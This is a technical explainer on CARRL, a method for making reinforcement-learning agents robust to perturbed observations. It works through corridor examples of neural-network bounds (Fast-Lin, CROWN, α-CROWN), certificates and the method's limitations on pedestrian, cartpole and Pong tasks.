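CARRL uses mathematics developed to check image classifiers. Given an image and a budget, a checking program tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget would change the classifier's label, and returns yes, no or unsure. This suits classifiers better than agents, because an agent has to act whatever the result. Everett and colleagues give two other reasons. Classifier designers usually treat all wrong labels as equally bad, but one wrong turn may delay a robot by two seconds and another may cause a collision. A wrong turn, unlike a wrong label, also affects later decisions. Q-values reflect both differences, so Lütjens and colleagues used the same mathematics to choose which action the agent should take, given all the states it might be in.

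A small invented example shows why the two questions differ. A robot in a corridor has to get past a pedestrian who is standing s metres from the left-hand wall. Action A passes him on the left, and action B takes a longer route round on the right. The robot's network has one input and two hidden units, and its Q-values are

Q(s, A) = 1 − 2·ReLU(1 − s)

Q(s, B) = 0.5 + ReLU(1.2 − s)

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Action A is worth 1 if the gap on the left is at least a metre, and its value falls by 0.2 for every 10 centimetres below that. Action B is worth 0.5 if the pedestrian is 1.2 metres or more from the left-hand wall, and more if he is closer, because that leaves more room on the right.

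The sensor reports s = 1.1 and the budget is 0.4, so the true distance is between 0.7 and 1.5. At the reported distance, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6, so the greedy rule goes left. A verifier would find this decision sensitive, because B is the better action whenever s is below 0.9. But A is better everywhere else in the ball, so knowing that the decision is sensitive isn't enough to choose between them.

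### The worst-case rule

The worst-case rule scores each action by its lowest Q-value over the ε-ball and takes the action with the highest score:

a\* = the action a that maximises Q_L(a), where Q_L(a) = min over s in the ε-ball of Q(s, a)

In the corridor, A does worst when the pedestrian is 0.7 metres from the wall, where its Q-value is 0.4. B does worst at 1.2 metres and beyond, where its Q-value is 0.5. The rule therefore picks B. If the reading was accurate, B's Q-value is 0.6, which is 0.4 lower than A's 1.0.

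The rule can assume a different worst-case position for the pedestrian when it judges each action. It judges A as if he were near the left-hand wall and B as if he were well away from it, though he can't be in both places. A simpler precaution, which works differently, is to pretend that the pedestrian is wider than he is. Lütjens and colleagues point out that Q-values also contain information about how things move, such as how readily the other person gives way. In two situations that Everett and colleagues plotted, enlarging the other person gave lower values than CARRL's bounds, so it would have been more cautious.

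A graph is enough to find the lowest Q-values of a network with one input and two hidden units, but finding them is much harder for a real network. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting 0. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network is linear and its minimum is easy to find, but n units that could be on or off allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The pedestrian-avoidance network has two layers of 64 units. If only 30 of these could switch within the ball, there would be up to about a billion combinations.

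Exact solvers can rule out many combinations without trying them, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, report that Reluplex, an exact solver, could take a few hours to check one input to a network with 300 hidden units. They also proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the smallest harmful ℓ1 perturbation to within a factor of about the natural logarithm of the number of units.

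Sampling many states from the ball is fast but can overestimate the worst-case Q-value. The lowest Q-value among a thousand samples is never below the true minimum and may be above it, so the agent could miss the one position in which passing on the left causes a collision. To be safe, it needs a lower bound that is guaranteed not to exceed the true minimum.

An agent can apply the exact rule when the possible states are few enough to list. In a version of Pong in which an attacker moves the ball down by a whole number of pixels, Everett and colleagues had the agent make copies of its observation with the ball moved back up by 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the attacker's budget. The agent ran the network on all the copies at once and applied the exact rule. For continuous sensor readings, CARRL replaces each exact minimum with a lower bound that it can compute quickly.

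### Fast-Lin: bounding the network with straight lines

Everett and colleagues compute that bound with a method based on Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues published for image classifiers. The name refers to its linear approximation of ReLUs. The first step is to find the range of inputs that each ReLU can receive. If z is the input to a unit, l its lower limit and u its upper limit, there are three cases:

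- The unit is *active* if l and u are both positive. It passes z through unchanged.
- The unit is *inactive* if l and u are both negative. It outputs 0.
- The unit is *undecided* if l is negative and u is positive. Its graph has a bend inside the range.

Active and inactive units are already linear. For an undecided unit, Fast-Lin traps the bent graph between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), for z between l and u

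The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. This is a convex relaxation. The unit's true output always lies between the lines, but the calculation also allows values there that the unit cannot produce.

In the corridor, the unit behind A receives 1 − s, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.3. It is undecided, and its lines have a slope of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The network multiplies its output by −2, so a *high* output makes A look bad, and a lower bound on A's Q-value needs the upper line:

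Q(s, A) ≥ 1 − 2 × 0.375 × (1 − s + 0.5) = 0.75s − 0.125

This is lowest over the ball at s = 0.7, where it equals 0.4. That value is exact because the upper line touches the ReLU's graph at that end of the range.

The unit behind B receives 1.2 − s, which ranges from −0.3 to 0.5. It is undecided too, with a slope of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The network adds its output to B's value, so this time the lower bound needs the lower line:

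Q(s, B) ≥ 0.5 + 0.625 × (1.2 − s) = 1.25 − 0.625s

This has a minimum of 0.3125 at s = 1.5, below the true minimum of 0.5. The lower line is −0.1875 there, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

For a deeper network, the algorithm repeats this calculation layer by layer. The inputs to the first layer of ReLUs are linear in the state, so their ranges are easy to find, and these ranges determine the first layer's lines. The algorithm then treats each unit in the second layer as the output of a smaller network and uses the first layer's lines to find its range. That gives the second layer's lines, and so on until the algorithm reaches the Q-values. At each undecided unit, it picks the upper or lower line depending on whether the unit's output lowers or raises the quantity being bounded.

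Fast-Lin keeps a linear function of the original state, so it tracks how the units depend on each other, which interval bound propagation, the method RADIAL uses in training, does not do. If two units both output s, which lies between 0.7 and 1.5, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, interval bound propagation bounds the difference only between −0.8 and 0.8. With Fast-Lin, the linear functions cancel and give 0.

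For an action a, the result is one linear function that is never above the Q-value anywhere in the ball:

Q(s, a) ≥ c · s + Γ, with c = W⁽ᵐ⁾ D⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ … D⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾

The W's are the weights of the m layers, using only the last layer's row for action a. Each D is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each unit is 1 if the unit is active, 0 if it is inactive and u/(u − l) if it is undecided. Γ contains all the terms that don't depend on the state, including the offsets of the upper lines. For A, c is −2 × 0.375 × (−1) = 0.75 and Γ is −0.125.

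### A separate budget for each input

It remains to find the lowest value of this linear function over the ball. The original Fast-Lin assumes one ε for all inputs, so Lütjens and colleagues adapted this step to a separate budget for each input. Any state in the ball is the observation plus a step y, scaled input by input:

s = s_obs + ε ⊙ y, with ‖y‖p ≤ 1, where ⊙ means multiplication input by input

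Substituting this into c · s + Γ leaves only one term that depends on y, and the lowest value of that term is a standard result about norms:

Q_l(a) = c · s_obs + Γ − ‖ε ⊙ c‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The ℓq norm is called the *dual* of the ℓp norm. If the ball is an ℓ∞ box, q is 1, and the formula multiplies each input's budget by the size of its coefficient and subtracts the sum, because the attacker can push every input as far as possible in its most harmful direction. If the ball is an ℓ2 disc, q is 2, and the attacker must divide one budget between the inputs.

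Take a robot with coefficients of 0.5 for the pedestrian's east–west position, −0.3 for his north–south position and 2 for his speed, and budgets of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Under ℓ∞ the formula subtracts 0.1 + 0.03 + 0 = 0.13 from the value at the observation, and under ℓ2 it subtracts about 0.104. The speed has by far the largest coefficient but subtracts nothing, because its sensor is assumed to be exact. A single budget of 0.2 for all three inputs would subtract 0.56 under ℓ∞. (In a real network the coefficients would change too, since larger budgets leave more ReLUs undecided.)

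Everett and colleagues compute the ranges inside the network from the whole box s_obs ± ε, even when the ball is a disc or a diamond. The bound remains valid because the box contains the ball. It may be lower than necessary, however, because a unit can count as undecided when only a state in the corner of the box, outside the ball, could switch it.

CARRL computes Q_l for every action and takes the action with the highest Q_l. This requires only matrix arithmetic, with no search or optimisation program, and took about 2 milliseconds per decision in the pedestrian task.

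### When a loose bound changes the action

In the corridor, CARRL's lower bounds are 0.4 for A and 0.3125 for B, so it goes left, whereas the exact worst-case rule goes right. Both bounds are valid, but CARRL still makes the same choice as the greedy rule it was meant to improve on.

Lütjens and colleagues used one symbol for the computed bound and called the action that maximises it "optimal". Everett and colleagues separate the computed bound from the exact minimum and place a third quantity between them:

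Q(s_obs, a) ≥ Q_L(a) ≥ Q_LP(a) ≥ Q_l(a)

The first inequality holds because the observation is in the ball, so the minimum can't be higher than the value there. Q_LP is the answer to a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. The programme replaces each undecided ReLU with a triangle, which requires the output to be at least 0, at least z and no higher than Fast-Lin's upper line. Fast-Lin uses only one line below the graph, which makes it faster but its bound looser. For B, the triangle rules out the negative output of −0.1875, and the linear programme gives 0.5.

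Loose bounds don't change CARRL's choice if they are equally loose for every action. If Fast-Lin had underestimated both A and B by 0.1875, B would still have had the higher bound. In the corridor, the bound for A is exact but the bound for B is loose, so CARRL switches from A to B too late. The exact rule switches when ε reaches 0.35 and CARRL switches at about 0.46, so they disagree only for budgets between those values.

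How often this happens on a real task depends on the network. In the pedestrian simulation, Everett and colleagues found that Fast-Lin and the linear programme led to the same action on more than 99% of steps at budgets below 0.1, but diverged at larger budgets. This comparison can't detect mistakes that the two bounds share, because neither gives the exact minimum.

### Three claims about the chosen action

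Everett and colleagues prove three claims about these rules. All three concern the network's own Q-values, so they assume that the network has learned the right values. They also assume that the true state is inside the ball.

**Avoiding a bad action.** Suppose that, for some threshold q, action a′ has a Q-value of q or less somewhere in the ball, and another action a″ has a Q-value above q everywhere in the ball. Then the exact worst-case rule does not choose a′, because the lowest value of a′ is at most q and the lowest value of a″ is above q. The greedy rule can still choose a′, since it uses only the Q-values at the observed state.

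With a threshold of 0.45, the claim rules out going left (action A) in the corridor, because A falls to 0.4 at one end of the ball while B never falls below 0.5. CARRL still goes left, so the claim does not hold for CARRL as stated. A stricter version, which requires the *computed bound* for a″ to be above q, does hold. CARRL then cannot choose a′, because the computed bound for a′ is no higher than its true minimum. B's computed bound of 0.3125 is too low to meet this condition.

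CARRL makes the same choice as the exact worst-case rule if its computed bound Q_l(a) equals g(Q_L(a)), where Q_L(a) is the exact minimum and g is a strictly increasing function. Such a function preserves order, so the action with the highest exact minimum also has the highest computed bound. Everett and colleagues write "strictly monotonic", but that would also allow a decreasing function, which reverses the order. In the corridor, the exact minimums are 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, and the computed bounds are 0.4 and 0.3125. A decreasing function fits both pairs, yet CARRL chooses A and the exact rule chooses B.

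An agent can't normally test this condition, because it doesn't know the exact minimums, but it can test for the special case where each ReLU stays either active or inactive throughout the ball. The network is then linear there, and Fast-Lin's bound for every action is exact. In the corridor, this holds for budgets below 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the unit behind A is always inactive and the unit behind B is always active, the worst cases are 1.0 and 0.55, and both rules select left. In a large network, some unit will usually be undecided at any budget worth defending against.

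**Bounding the loss.** The third claim provides CARRL's certificate. Let s₀ be the true state, which the agent doesn't know, a_best the action with the highest Q-value there and a_C the action that CARRL chooses. Fast-Lin can also compute an upper bound Q_u(a) for each action by swapping the two lines. Then

0 ≤ Q(s₀, a_best) − Q(s₀, a_C) ≤ max over a of Q_u(a) − Q_l(a_C)

The first inequality holds because a_best is at least as good as any other action at s₀. The second holds because s₀ is in the ball, so the Q-value of a_best is at most the highest upper bound, and the Q-value of a_C is at least its own lower bound. Subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound gives the result.

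CARRL's certificate bounds how much the agent loses by not knowing the true state. It doesn't prove that the agent chose the best action for that state. Everett and colleagues stress that no amount of computation could reveal that action, because the agent lacks information about the world. They also distinguish the certificate from the verification of a decision.

The proof does not depend on how the agent chose its action, so the same formula gives a certificate for any action, including the greedy one. The highest upper bound is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the action with the highest lower bound, which CARRL picks, has the smallest certificate.

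In the corridor, the upper bounds are 1.375 for A and 1.0 for B. CARRL chooses A, whose lower bound is 0.4, so its certificate is 1.375 − 0.4 = 0.975. The true worst loss is 0.6, which occurs when the pedestrian is 0.7 metres from the wall, where B is worth 1.0 and A is worth 0.4. The certificate exceeds the true worst loss by 0.375 entirely because of A's upper bound, since no position of the pedestrian makes A worth more than 1.0.

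The formula can overstate the loss even with exact bounds, because the highest and lowest values may occur at different states. If A's value ranges from 0 to 1 across the ball and B's value is slightly lower at every state, choosing A would never lose anything, but its certificate would be 1.

Comparing the two actions at the same state avoids this. Weng and colleagues do so for classifiers by subtracting one row of final-layer weights from another and bounding the difference directly. Applied to the corridor, still with Fast-Lin's parallel lines, this gives

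Q(s, B) − Q(s, A) ≤ −0.5 + 0.625 × (1.5 − s) + 0.75 × (1.5 − s)

which is highest at s = 0.7, where it equals 0.6, exactly the true worst loss. The cost is a separate bound for each alternative action.

### Tighter bounds

Everett and colleagues attribute much of CARRL's excess caution at large budgets to the lower line. The wider the range of a ReLU's input, the further that line falls below zero, and the error passes on to later layers. They suggested replacing Fast-Lin with CROWN, a generalisation of Fast-Lin that Zhang, Weng and colleagues developed in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN also handles units other than ReLUs, and it lets the lower line have any slope α between 0 and 1. The bound is valid for any of these slopes because the line passes through the origin and never rises above the ReLU's graph.

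For B, the lower bound with slope α is 0.5 − 0.3α. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.625 gives 0.3125. A slope of 0 gives 0.5, the exact minimum, and the robot goes right.

CROWN's standard rule for choosing the slope would not give this answer. It sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU's graph. The unit behind B has u = 0.5 and l = −0.3, so CROWN sets the slope to 1, and B's bound falls to 0.2. A line that fits well on average can fit badly at the point that determines the minimum. The same rule improves the certificate for A from 0.975 to 0.6, because it sets the slope for A's unit to 0, which lowers A's upper bound from 1.375 to 1.0. On large image classifiers, CROWN proved robustness against perturbations 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could, and took at most about twice as long.

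*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) made the slopes adjustable. Its method, α-CROWN, starts with initial slopes and improves them by gradient steps until the bound stops rising. For B it would move α towards 0 and arrive at 0.5. If the ranges inside the network stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear programme. α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes that determine those ranges, so it can give a tighter bound than a linear programme that keeps them fixed. It runs on graphics processors, which linear-programming software uses poorly.

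Dividing the ball can also tighten a bound. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes methods that split the set of inputs into cells, bound each cell separately and keep the lowest result. Splitting the corridor ball at 1.1 corrects CARRL's mistake. Between 0.7 and 1.1, the unit behind B is always on and B's lowest value is 0.6. Between 1.1 and 1.5, the unit's input ranges only from −0.3 to 0.1, so the slope falls to 0.25 and the bound is 0.425. B's bound for the whole ball is the lower of the two, 0.425.

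The robot can choose B without finding B's exact minimum of 0.5. A is worth only 0.4 at s = 0.7, so its worst case is at most 0.4, and B's lower bound of 0.425 is already higher. An agent could use this test to decide when to stop refining its bounds.

The table compares these methods on the corridor example.

| Method | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
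| Linear programme | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Fast-Lin, as in CARRL | 0.4 | 0.3125 | A |
| CROWN with its standard slopes | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |
| α-CROWN | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Fast-Lin on two halves of the ball | 0.4 | 0.425 | B |
| Interval bound propagation | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |

Interval bound propagation, the crudest method in the table, also gives the exact answer here because each Q-value depends on a single ReLU, so there are no dependencies between units for it to ignore. In larger networks, its bounds are usually much looser than those from linear functions. But both are valid, so an agent can compute both and keep the higher of the two lower bounds for each action.

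Dividing the ball works well for a robot with two uncertain coordinates. A grid with ten cells per coordinate has 100 cells, but with ten uncertain inputs it would have ten billion. Everett describes methods that save work by splitting only the cells that still affect the result. For images, Xu and colleagues split on ReLUs instead. They take an undecided unit, bound the case where it is on and the case where it is off, and repeat with other units where necessary. This method, called branch and bound, finds the exact answer if it has enough time and checks for combinations of on and off states that no input can produce. Their version was about 30 times faster than a basic one that used linear programmes.

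Without such splitting, solving the relaxed problem more exactly may not help much. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 years of processor time to solve it exactly for image classifiers. The gap between the perturbations that attacks found and those that the relaxation could rule out was not much smaller than with faster methods. They concluded that the relaxation itself limits this whole class of methods. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) showed that a relaxation tighter than the triangle can pass this limit while still treating one unit at a time.

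*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines adjustable slopes with branch and bound, came first of seven verification programs in that year's annual contest. A typical set of contest problems might consist of 100 questions with a limit of 3.6 minutes each, whereas a robot avoiding a pedestrian needs bounds for 11 actions in a fraction of a second. But the robot could use the best bounds available when its time runs out, because an unfinished search still gives a valid lower bound.

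### Penalising actions with uncertain values

The worst-case rule ignores how good an action might be if the state turns out to be favourable. Everett and colleagues also propose a rule that prefers actions whose value changes little across the ball. If Q_U(a) is the highest Q-value of an action in the ball, the *reduced-sensitivity rule* chooses the action that maximises

Q_L(a) − λ · (Q_U(a) − Q_L(a))

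λ sets how much weight the rule gives to the width of the range. At λ = 0, this is the worst-case rule. As λ grows, the width counts for more, until performance no longer affects the choice. In practice, the agent can use the computed bounds Q_l and Q_u in place of the exact values.

In the corridor, the computed range is 0.4 to 1.375 for A and 0.3125 to 1.0 for B. A has the higher lower bound but also the wider range, so the rule switches to B once λ exceeds about 0.30. B is the right answer, but the rule reaches it partly by accident, because it penalises A for its loose upper bound as well as for real uncertainty. A's computed range is 0.975 wide, while its true range is only 0.6 wide.

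A large λ can be dangerous. If the robot had a third action that always caused a collision and was worth −0.25 wherever the pedestrian was, that action would score −0.25 at any λ because its range has no width. With exact bounds, B scores 0.5 − 0.5λ and A scores 0.4 − 0.6λ, so the rule would choose the certain collision over both whenever λ is above 1.5.

### Policy networks and continuous actions

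PPO and many other algorithms train a network that outputs a preference for each action, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Everett and colleagues adapt CARRL to these algorithms by treating logits like Q-values. They use the same closed formula to compute a lower bound on each logit over the ball, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound. If the agent needs to act randomly, it can apply softmax to the lower bounds and sample an action from the resulting probabilities.

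A logit isn't an amount of reward, so with this substitution the third claim would bound a difference in preference. That bound doesn't limit how much return the agent might lose.

Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits in the same state, whereas the worst-case rule compares logits across states. For example, the logits for actions A and B might be 1 and 0 in one possible state, and 0 and 0.5 in another. Both actions then have a worst case of 0. Adding 10 to both logits in either state leaves every probability unchanged, but it affects which action has the better worst case. Adding it in the first state favours B, by 0.5 to 0, while adding it in the second favours A, by 1 to 0. Two networks with identical behaviour could therefore act differently once CARRL is added. Bounding the log probabilities would remove this ambiguity, but the algorithm would have to find bounds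 for softmax as well.

Both versions need a fixed list of actions. Lütjens and colleagues named continuous actions, such as a steering angle, as future work, and Everett and colleagues still listed them as an open question. No published extension of CARRL seems to handle them. A network that takes the angle as an extra input could use the same formula to bound the value of any given angle, with a budget of zero for that input. The difficulty is that the agent would have to find the angle with the highest bound among infinitely many, and the lines inside the network change with the angle. It could compare a grid of angles, but a better one might lie between two of them. A policy network that outputs a single steering angle has a different problem, because it doesn't score the alternatives.

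## What CARRL's guarantee assumes, and what caution costs

Each time CARRL picks an action, it also computes a certificate, an upper limit on how much Q-value the agent can lose by not knowing the true state. In the corridor that limit was 0.975. Such a number tells a robot's owner something about real rewards only under four conditions:

1. The true state is inside the ε-ball, so the budget is at least as large as the real error.
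2. The network's Q-values are correct.
3. The computed bounds are close to the exact ones. Loose bounds never make the certificate false, but they can make it too large to be useful, and they can change which action CARRL takes.
4. The agent's observations are accurate from the next step on. A Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it sees the true state from then on.

### Verified is not the same as certified

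Everett and colleagues call a decision *verified robust* when a program has proved that no perturbation within the budget would change it. A *complete* program settles this question for every input, while one that is only *sound* never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. They use *certificate* to mean information that shows how good a solution is, even when nobody knows the best one. For example, a driver who has found a 12-kilometre route and can prove that no route is shorter than 11 kilometres knows that hers is at most one kilometre longer than the shortest route.

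CARRL's decision to go left in the corridor has a certificate, but no program could verify that left is the best action throughout the ball, because going right is better in part of it. When verification succeeds, it proves that the greedy action has the highest Q-value at every possible state, which is more than CARRL's certificate can usually prove. The agent then loses nothing by the network's own values. When verification fails, it doesn't show how large the loss might be.

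Other papers use "verification" and "certification" differently. In 2019 Lütjens and colleagues called the slow, exact methods "verification" and the fast, approximate ones "certification". *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies an action by finding a perturbation size below which the action does not change. Everett and colleagues would call this verification. *CROP* also certifies the total reward of an episode, which CARRL does not do.

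### The three simulated tests

For the pedestrian task, Everett and colleagues trained a DQN on accurate observations for 400,000 steps and then added CARRL. In the main tests, the pedestrian walked straight towards his goal at constant speed without trying to avoid the robot. Each data point is an average of 100 trials across five random seeds. Attacks moved his reported position by up to 23 centimetres in each coordinate, and random noise moved it by up to 50. As the attacks or noise grew, the ordinary DQN collided far more often. Raising CARRL's budget reduced collisions, and the reward also rose until the budget reached about 0.1 metres.

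The second task was cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The agent earns a point for every step that the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical, up to 200. The network had only two layers of four units, and the tests used 200 random starting conditions. An attack with a budget of 0.075 on all four inputs cut the average reward from 200 to 105. With CARRL's budget set to 0.1, the average reward under the same attack was 200 again. The attack was large, since one of the inputs is the pole's angle in radians, and 0.075 radians is about 4.3 degrees, more than a third of the tilt that ends the episode.

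The recovery to 200 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack was designed for the greedy agent rather than CARRL. The attack finds the action with the lowest Q-value at the true state, then shifts each reading by the full budget in the direction that should make the greedy rule choose that action. An attacker who knew about CARRL would look for the reading that leads CARRL to its worst choice. The certificate would still hold against that attacker, since it covers every state in the ball, but the score might fall below 200.

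Venkatesh and colleagues aimed attacks at a worst-case rule on the small navigation task described earlier. The version closest to CARRL considers the whole ε-ball and keeps no memory of earlier readings. Its average return was −26.0 under an attacker that searched for readings to mislead it, compared with −20.8 for an ordinary DQN under the equivalent attack. Its network had learned from pessimistic targets and did badly even without an attack, so the result doesn't show how CARRL would do on a normally trained network. But it does show that taking the worst case over the ball does not in itself protect an agent against an attacker who expects it.

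Pong, the third task, is the only one with images as input. In each frame the attacker found the ball and moved it down by up to seven pixels, which makes an undefended agent put its paddle too low and miss. Everett and colleagues ran 50 games with various combinations of attack and budget. The defended agent took the exact worst case over a few possible ball positions instead of using Fast-Lin's bounds, so it had to know in advance that the attacker would move only the ball, and only downwards. The result supports the worst-case rule, but it is not evidence that CARRL's bounds would be useful for a large image network when an attacker can alter every pixel a little.

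Wu and colleagues describe CARRL as suitable only for low-dimensional environments, because it relies on linear bounds, and they left it out of their Atari tests. They ran it on cartpole and on a highway-driving simulator whose state has 25 numbers. Their certification method adds random noise to the agent's observations. On cartpole, CARRL's advantage over other methods appeared as the noise grew. In the highway simulator, CARRL had an advantage when the noise was small, but RADIAL had higher certified rewards when the noise was large.

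### A budget that covers the real error

The proofs assume that the agent's budget equals the attacker's, though a larger budget would also work, since the ball would still contain the true state. In all three tasks, the agent budget with the highest reward under attack rose with the size of the attack, and in cartpole and Pong the two were close. This makes sense when the attacker always uses its full budget, because a smaller agent budget leaves the true state outside the ball and a larger one makes the agent guard against errors that never happen.

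A defender doesn't know the attacker's budget in advance. Everett and colleagues found the best setting by trying many of them against an attack of known size, which isn't possible for an agent already deployed. They list as an open question how to tune the budget during operation without losing the guarantee.

There is a better way to set the budget for ordinary sensor noise, because manufacturers often publish the standard deviation of a sensor's error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Everett and colleagues suggest a budget of two standard deviations, which covers the error in one reading of one quantity with 95% confidence. But if the errors are independent, the chance that they stay within two standard deviations for both of the pedestrian's coordinates over 30 steps is only about 6%. A budget of four standard deviations raises that chance to more than 99%, but it also doubles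 the ball's width in each direction and makes the agent more cautious at every step.

The budget that gives the most reward may also be too small for the guarantee to hold. Random noise seldom reaches the edge of its range, and under uniform noise on cartpole the best budget was smaller than the largest possible error. On the pedestrian task, Lütjens and colleagues found no correlation between the amount of noise and the best budget.

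An improvement in reward does not show that CARRL's certificate was valid. In one of their cartpole experiments, noise of up to 0.25 on every input cut the reward from 199 to 141, and CARRL with a budget of 0.05 brought it back to 180, recovering two thirds of the loss. But the guarantee applied only when the reading was within 0.05 of the truth on all four inputs, which happens about once in 600 readings. Perhaps the reward improved because even a ball of radius 0.05 around a wrong reading often contains a state in which the pole is closer to falling, which pushes the agent towards the safer action.

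Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL on a problem outside its guarantee. The robot saw the pedestrian accurately, but the pedestrian was trying to run into it. Once a second he chose at random between heading for the robot's projected position and heading for his own goal, and in the most hostile setting he always chose the robot. Larger budgets reduced collisions, because a robot that allows for errors in someone's position keeps further away from him. Reward improved less than it did under false observations, though a budget above zero was best against every hostile pedestrian they tried. The budget works as a safety margin here, since the certificate does not cover how the pedestrian behaves.

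### Q-values that the network has learned correctly

Everett and colleagues assume that training has made the network's Q-values equal to the true optimal values, and admit that it never quite does. They suggest a simple correction. Suppose that no Q-value is wrong by more than α. The true value of the best action may then be α higher than its computed upper bound, and the true value of CARRL's action α lower than its lower bound, so

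true loss ≤ max over a of Q_u(a) − Q_l(a_C) + 2α

where a_C is CARRL's action. CARRL's choice stays the same, because subtracting α from every lower bound leaves their order unchanged.

The correction is simple, but α is hard to determine. It must cover the network's largest error at any state in the ball, which a low average error during training does not limit. Training also measures the gap between each Q-value and its target, rather than the Q-value's true error. By a standard result, if that gap never exceeds δ at any state, then α is at most δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.97, a largest gap of 0.01 allows an α of 0.33, which adds 0.67 to every certificate. In the pedestrian task, no decision can lower the return by more than 1.25, the difference between reaching the goal at once and colliding at once, so this correction could take up more than half of the range in which a certificate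 is informative. CAR-DQN would help because it trains the network to reduce the largest gap, but it does not prove a limit on that gap.

The Q-values are least reliable at large budgets. In the pedestrian task, the reward dropped sharply once the budget passed about 0.2 metres. At 2.0 metres the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even though its observations were accurate. Lütjens and colleagues attributed this to the size of the ball, which at 2.0 metres contains states far from anything in the training data, where the network's values may be meaningless. One wrongly low value is enough to mislead the agent, because it judges each action by its lowest value in the ball. Everett and colleagues add that very cautious actions take the robot to places it seldom visited during training, so the training data poorly covers even the centre of the ball.

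This conflicts with the previous condition. The budget has to be at least 0.23 metres to cover the strongest attack in the tests, and a budget that large is already in the range where the reward falls.

Better training would not entirely solve the problem. Lütjens and colleagues point out that an agent with perfect Q-values could still stop or flee if every action might lead to a collision. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and it commonly affects robots in crowds. The pedestrian task encourages it by penalising collisions but not failure to arrive. If moving forward could lead to a collision from even one state in the ball, a robot following the worst-case rule would choose never to arrive, however likely it was to reach its goal.

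### Bounds tight enough to act on

Loose bounds may also explain why the robot flees. In one situation that Everett and colleagues plotted, they sampled the largest ball densely and found a lowest Q-value of 0.3 for a sharp right turn, while CARRL's lower bound was 0.16. For the smallest ball, the bound was almost exact.

A comparison over 60 episodes tested whether CARRL's looser bounds make it perform differently from the slower linear programme. At budgets below 0.1, the two chose the same action on more than 99% of steps, and their rewards were very close. CARRL did slightly better when the budget was too small for the attack and slightly worse when it was too large. Its looser bounds have much the same effect as a slightly larger budget.

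The comparison is reassuring only for small budgets, and neither method gives the exact minimum. Because only two coordinates were uncertain, Everett and colleagues could have had the robot act on densely sampled minimums, like those in their plots, and directly measured how much of its caution came from the bounds.

In Pong, the agent used exact minimums instead of estimated bounds, but its reward still peaked when its budget roughly equalled the attacker's and fell at larger budgets. This suggests that tighter bounds might delay the drop in the pedestrian task but probably wouldn't prevent it.

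In return for its loose bounds, CARRL is fast. Everett and colleagues timed it on one desktop processor:

| Task | Ordinary DQN | CARRL |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 2 actions | 0.24 ms | 0.68 ms |
| Pedestrian avoidance, 11 actions | 0.30 ms | 1.85 ms |

A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels less than 2 millimetres in 1.85 milliseconds. The first version took about 20 milliseconds per decision because it queried the network separately for each of the 11 actions, whereas the later one bounds them all in parallel. The pedestrian timing varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.62 milliseconds, and a controller with a fixed deadline has to allow for its slowest decisions. These networks are also very small. Everett and colleagues expect the time to grow in proportion to network size, which would keep larger networks practical, but the bounds may still be too loose to use. Venkatesh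 and colleagues searched for the worst case instead, which made decisions between 2 and 34 times slower.

### Every decision certified, and the episode still fails

The condition about later observations is the easiest to overlook. An attacker who can falsify one reading can usually falsify the next one too, but the Q-values are calculated as if later readings will not be falsified.

Suppose a robot has to get past a pedestrian standing on one of two spots 40 centimetres apart. The budget is 20 centimetres, and at every step the attacker reports the pedestrian exactly halfway between the spots, so both remain possible. Getting past is worth 1, a collision is worth −0.25, and the discount factor is 0.97. The robot can pass on the left, pass on the right, take a detour that is worth 0.9 wherever the pedestrian is, or wait for one step. Its Q-values and bounds are exact.

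| Action | Q-value if he is on the left | Q-value if he is on the right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Pass on the right | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Take the detour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Waiting is worth 0.97 because a robot that sees clearly at the next step will pass on the correct side and earn 1, one step late. Waiting has the highest worst-case value, so the robot waits, with a certificate of 1 − 0.97 = 0.03. At the next step it gets the same reading and waits again. It never gets past the pedestrian, so it earns 0, although the detour would have earned 0.9 whatever the attacker did.

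None of the certificates was false. Each decision to wait lost exactly 0.03, and the losses added up:

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.97² × 0.03 + … = 0.03 / (1 − 0.97) = 1

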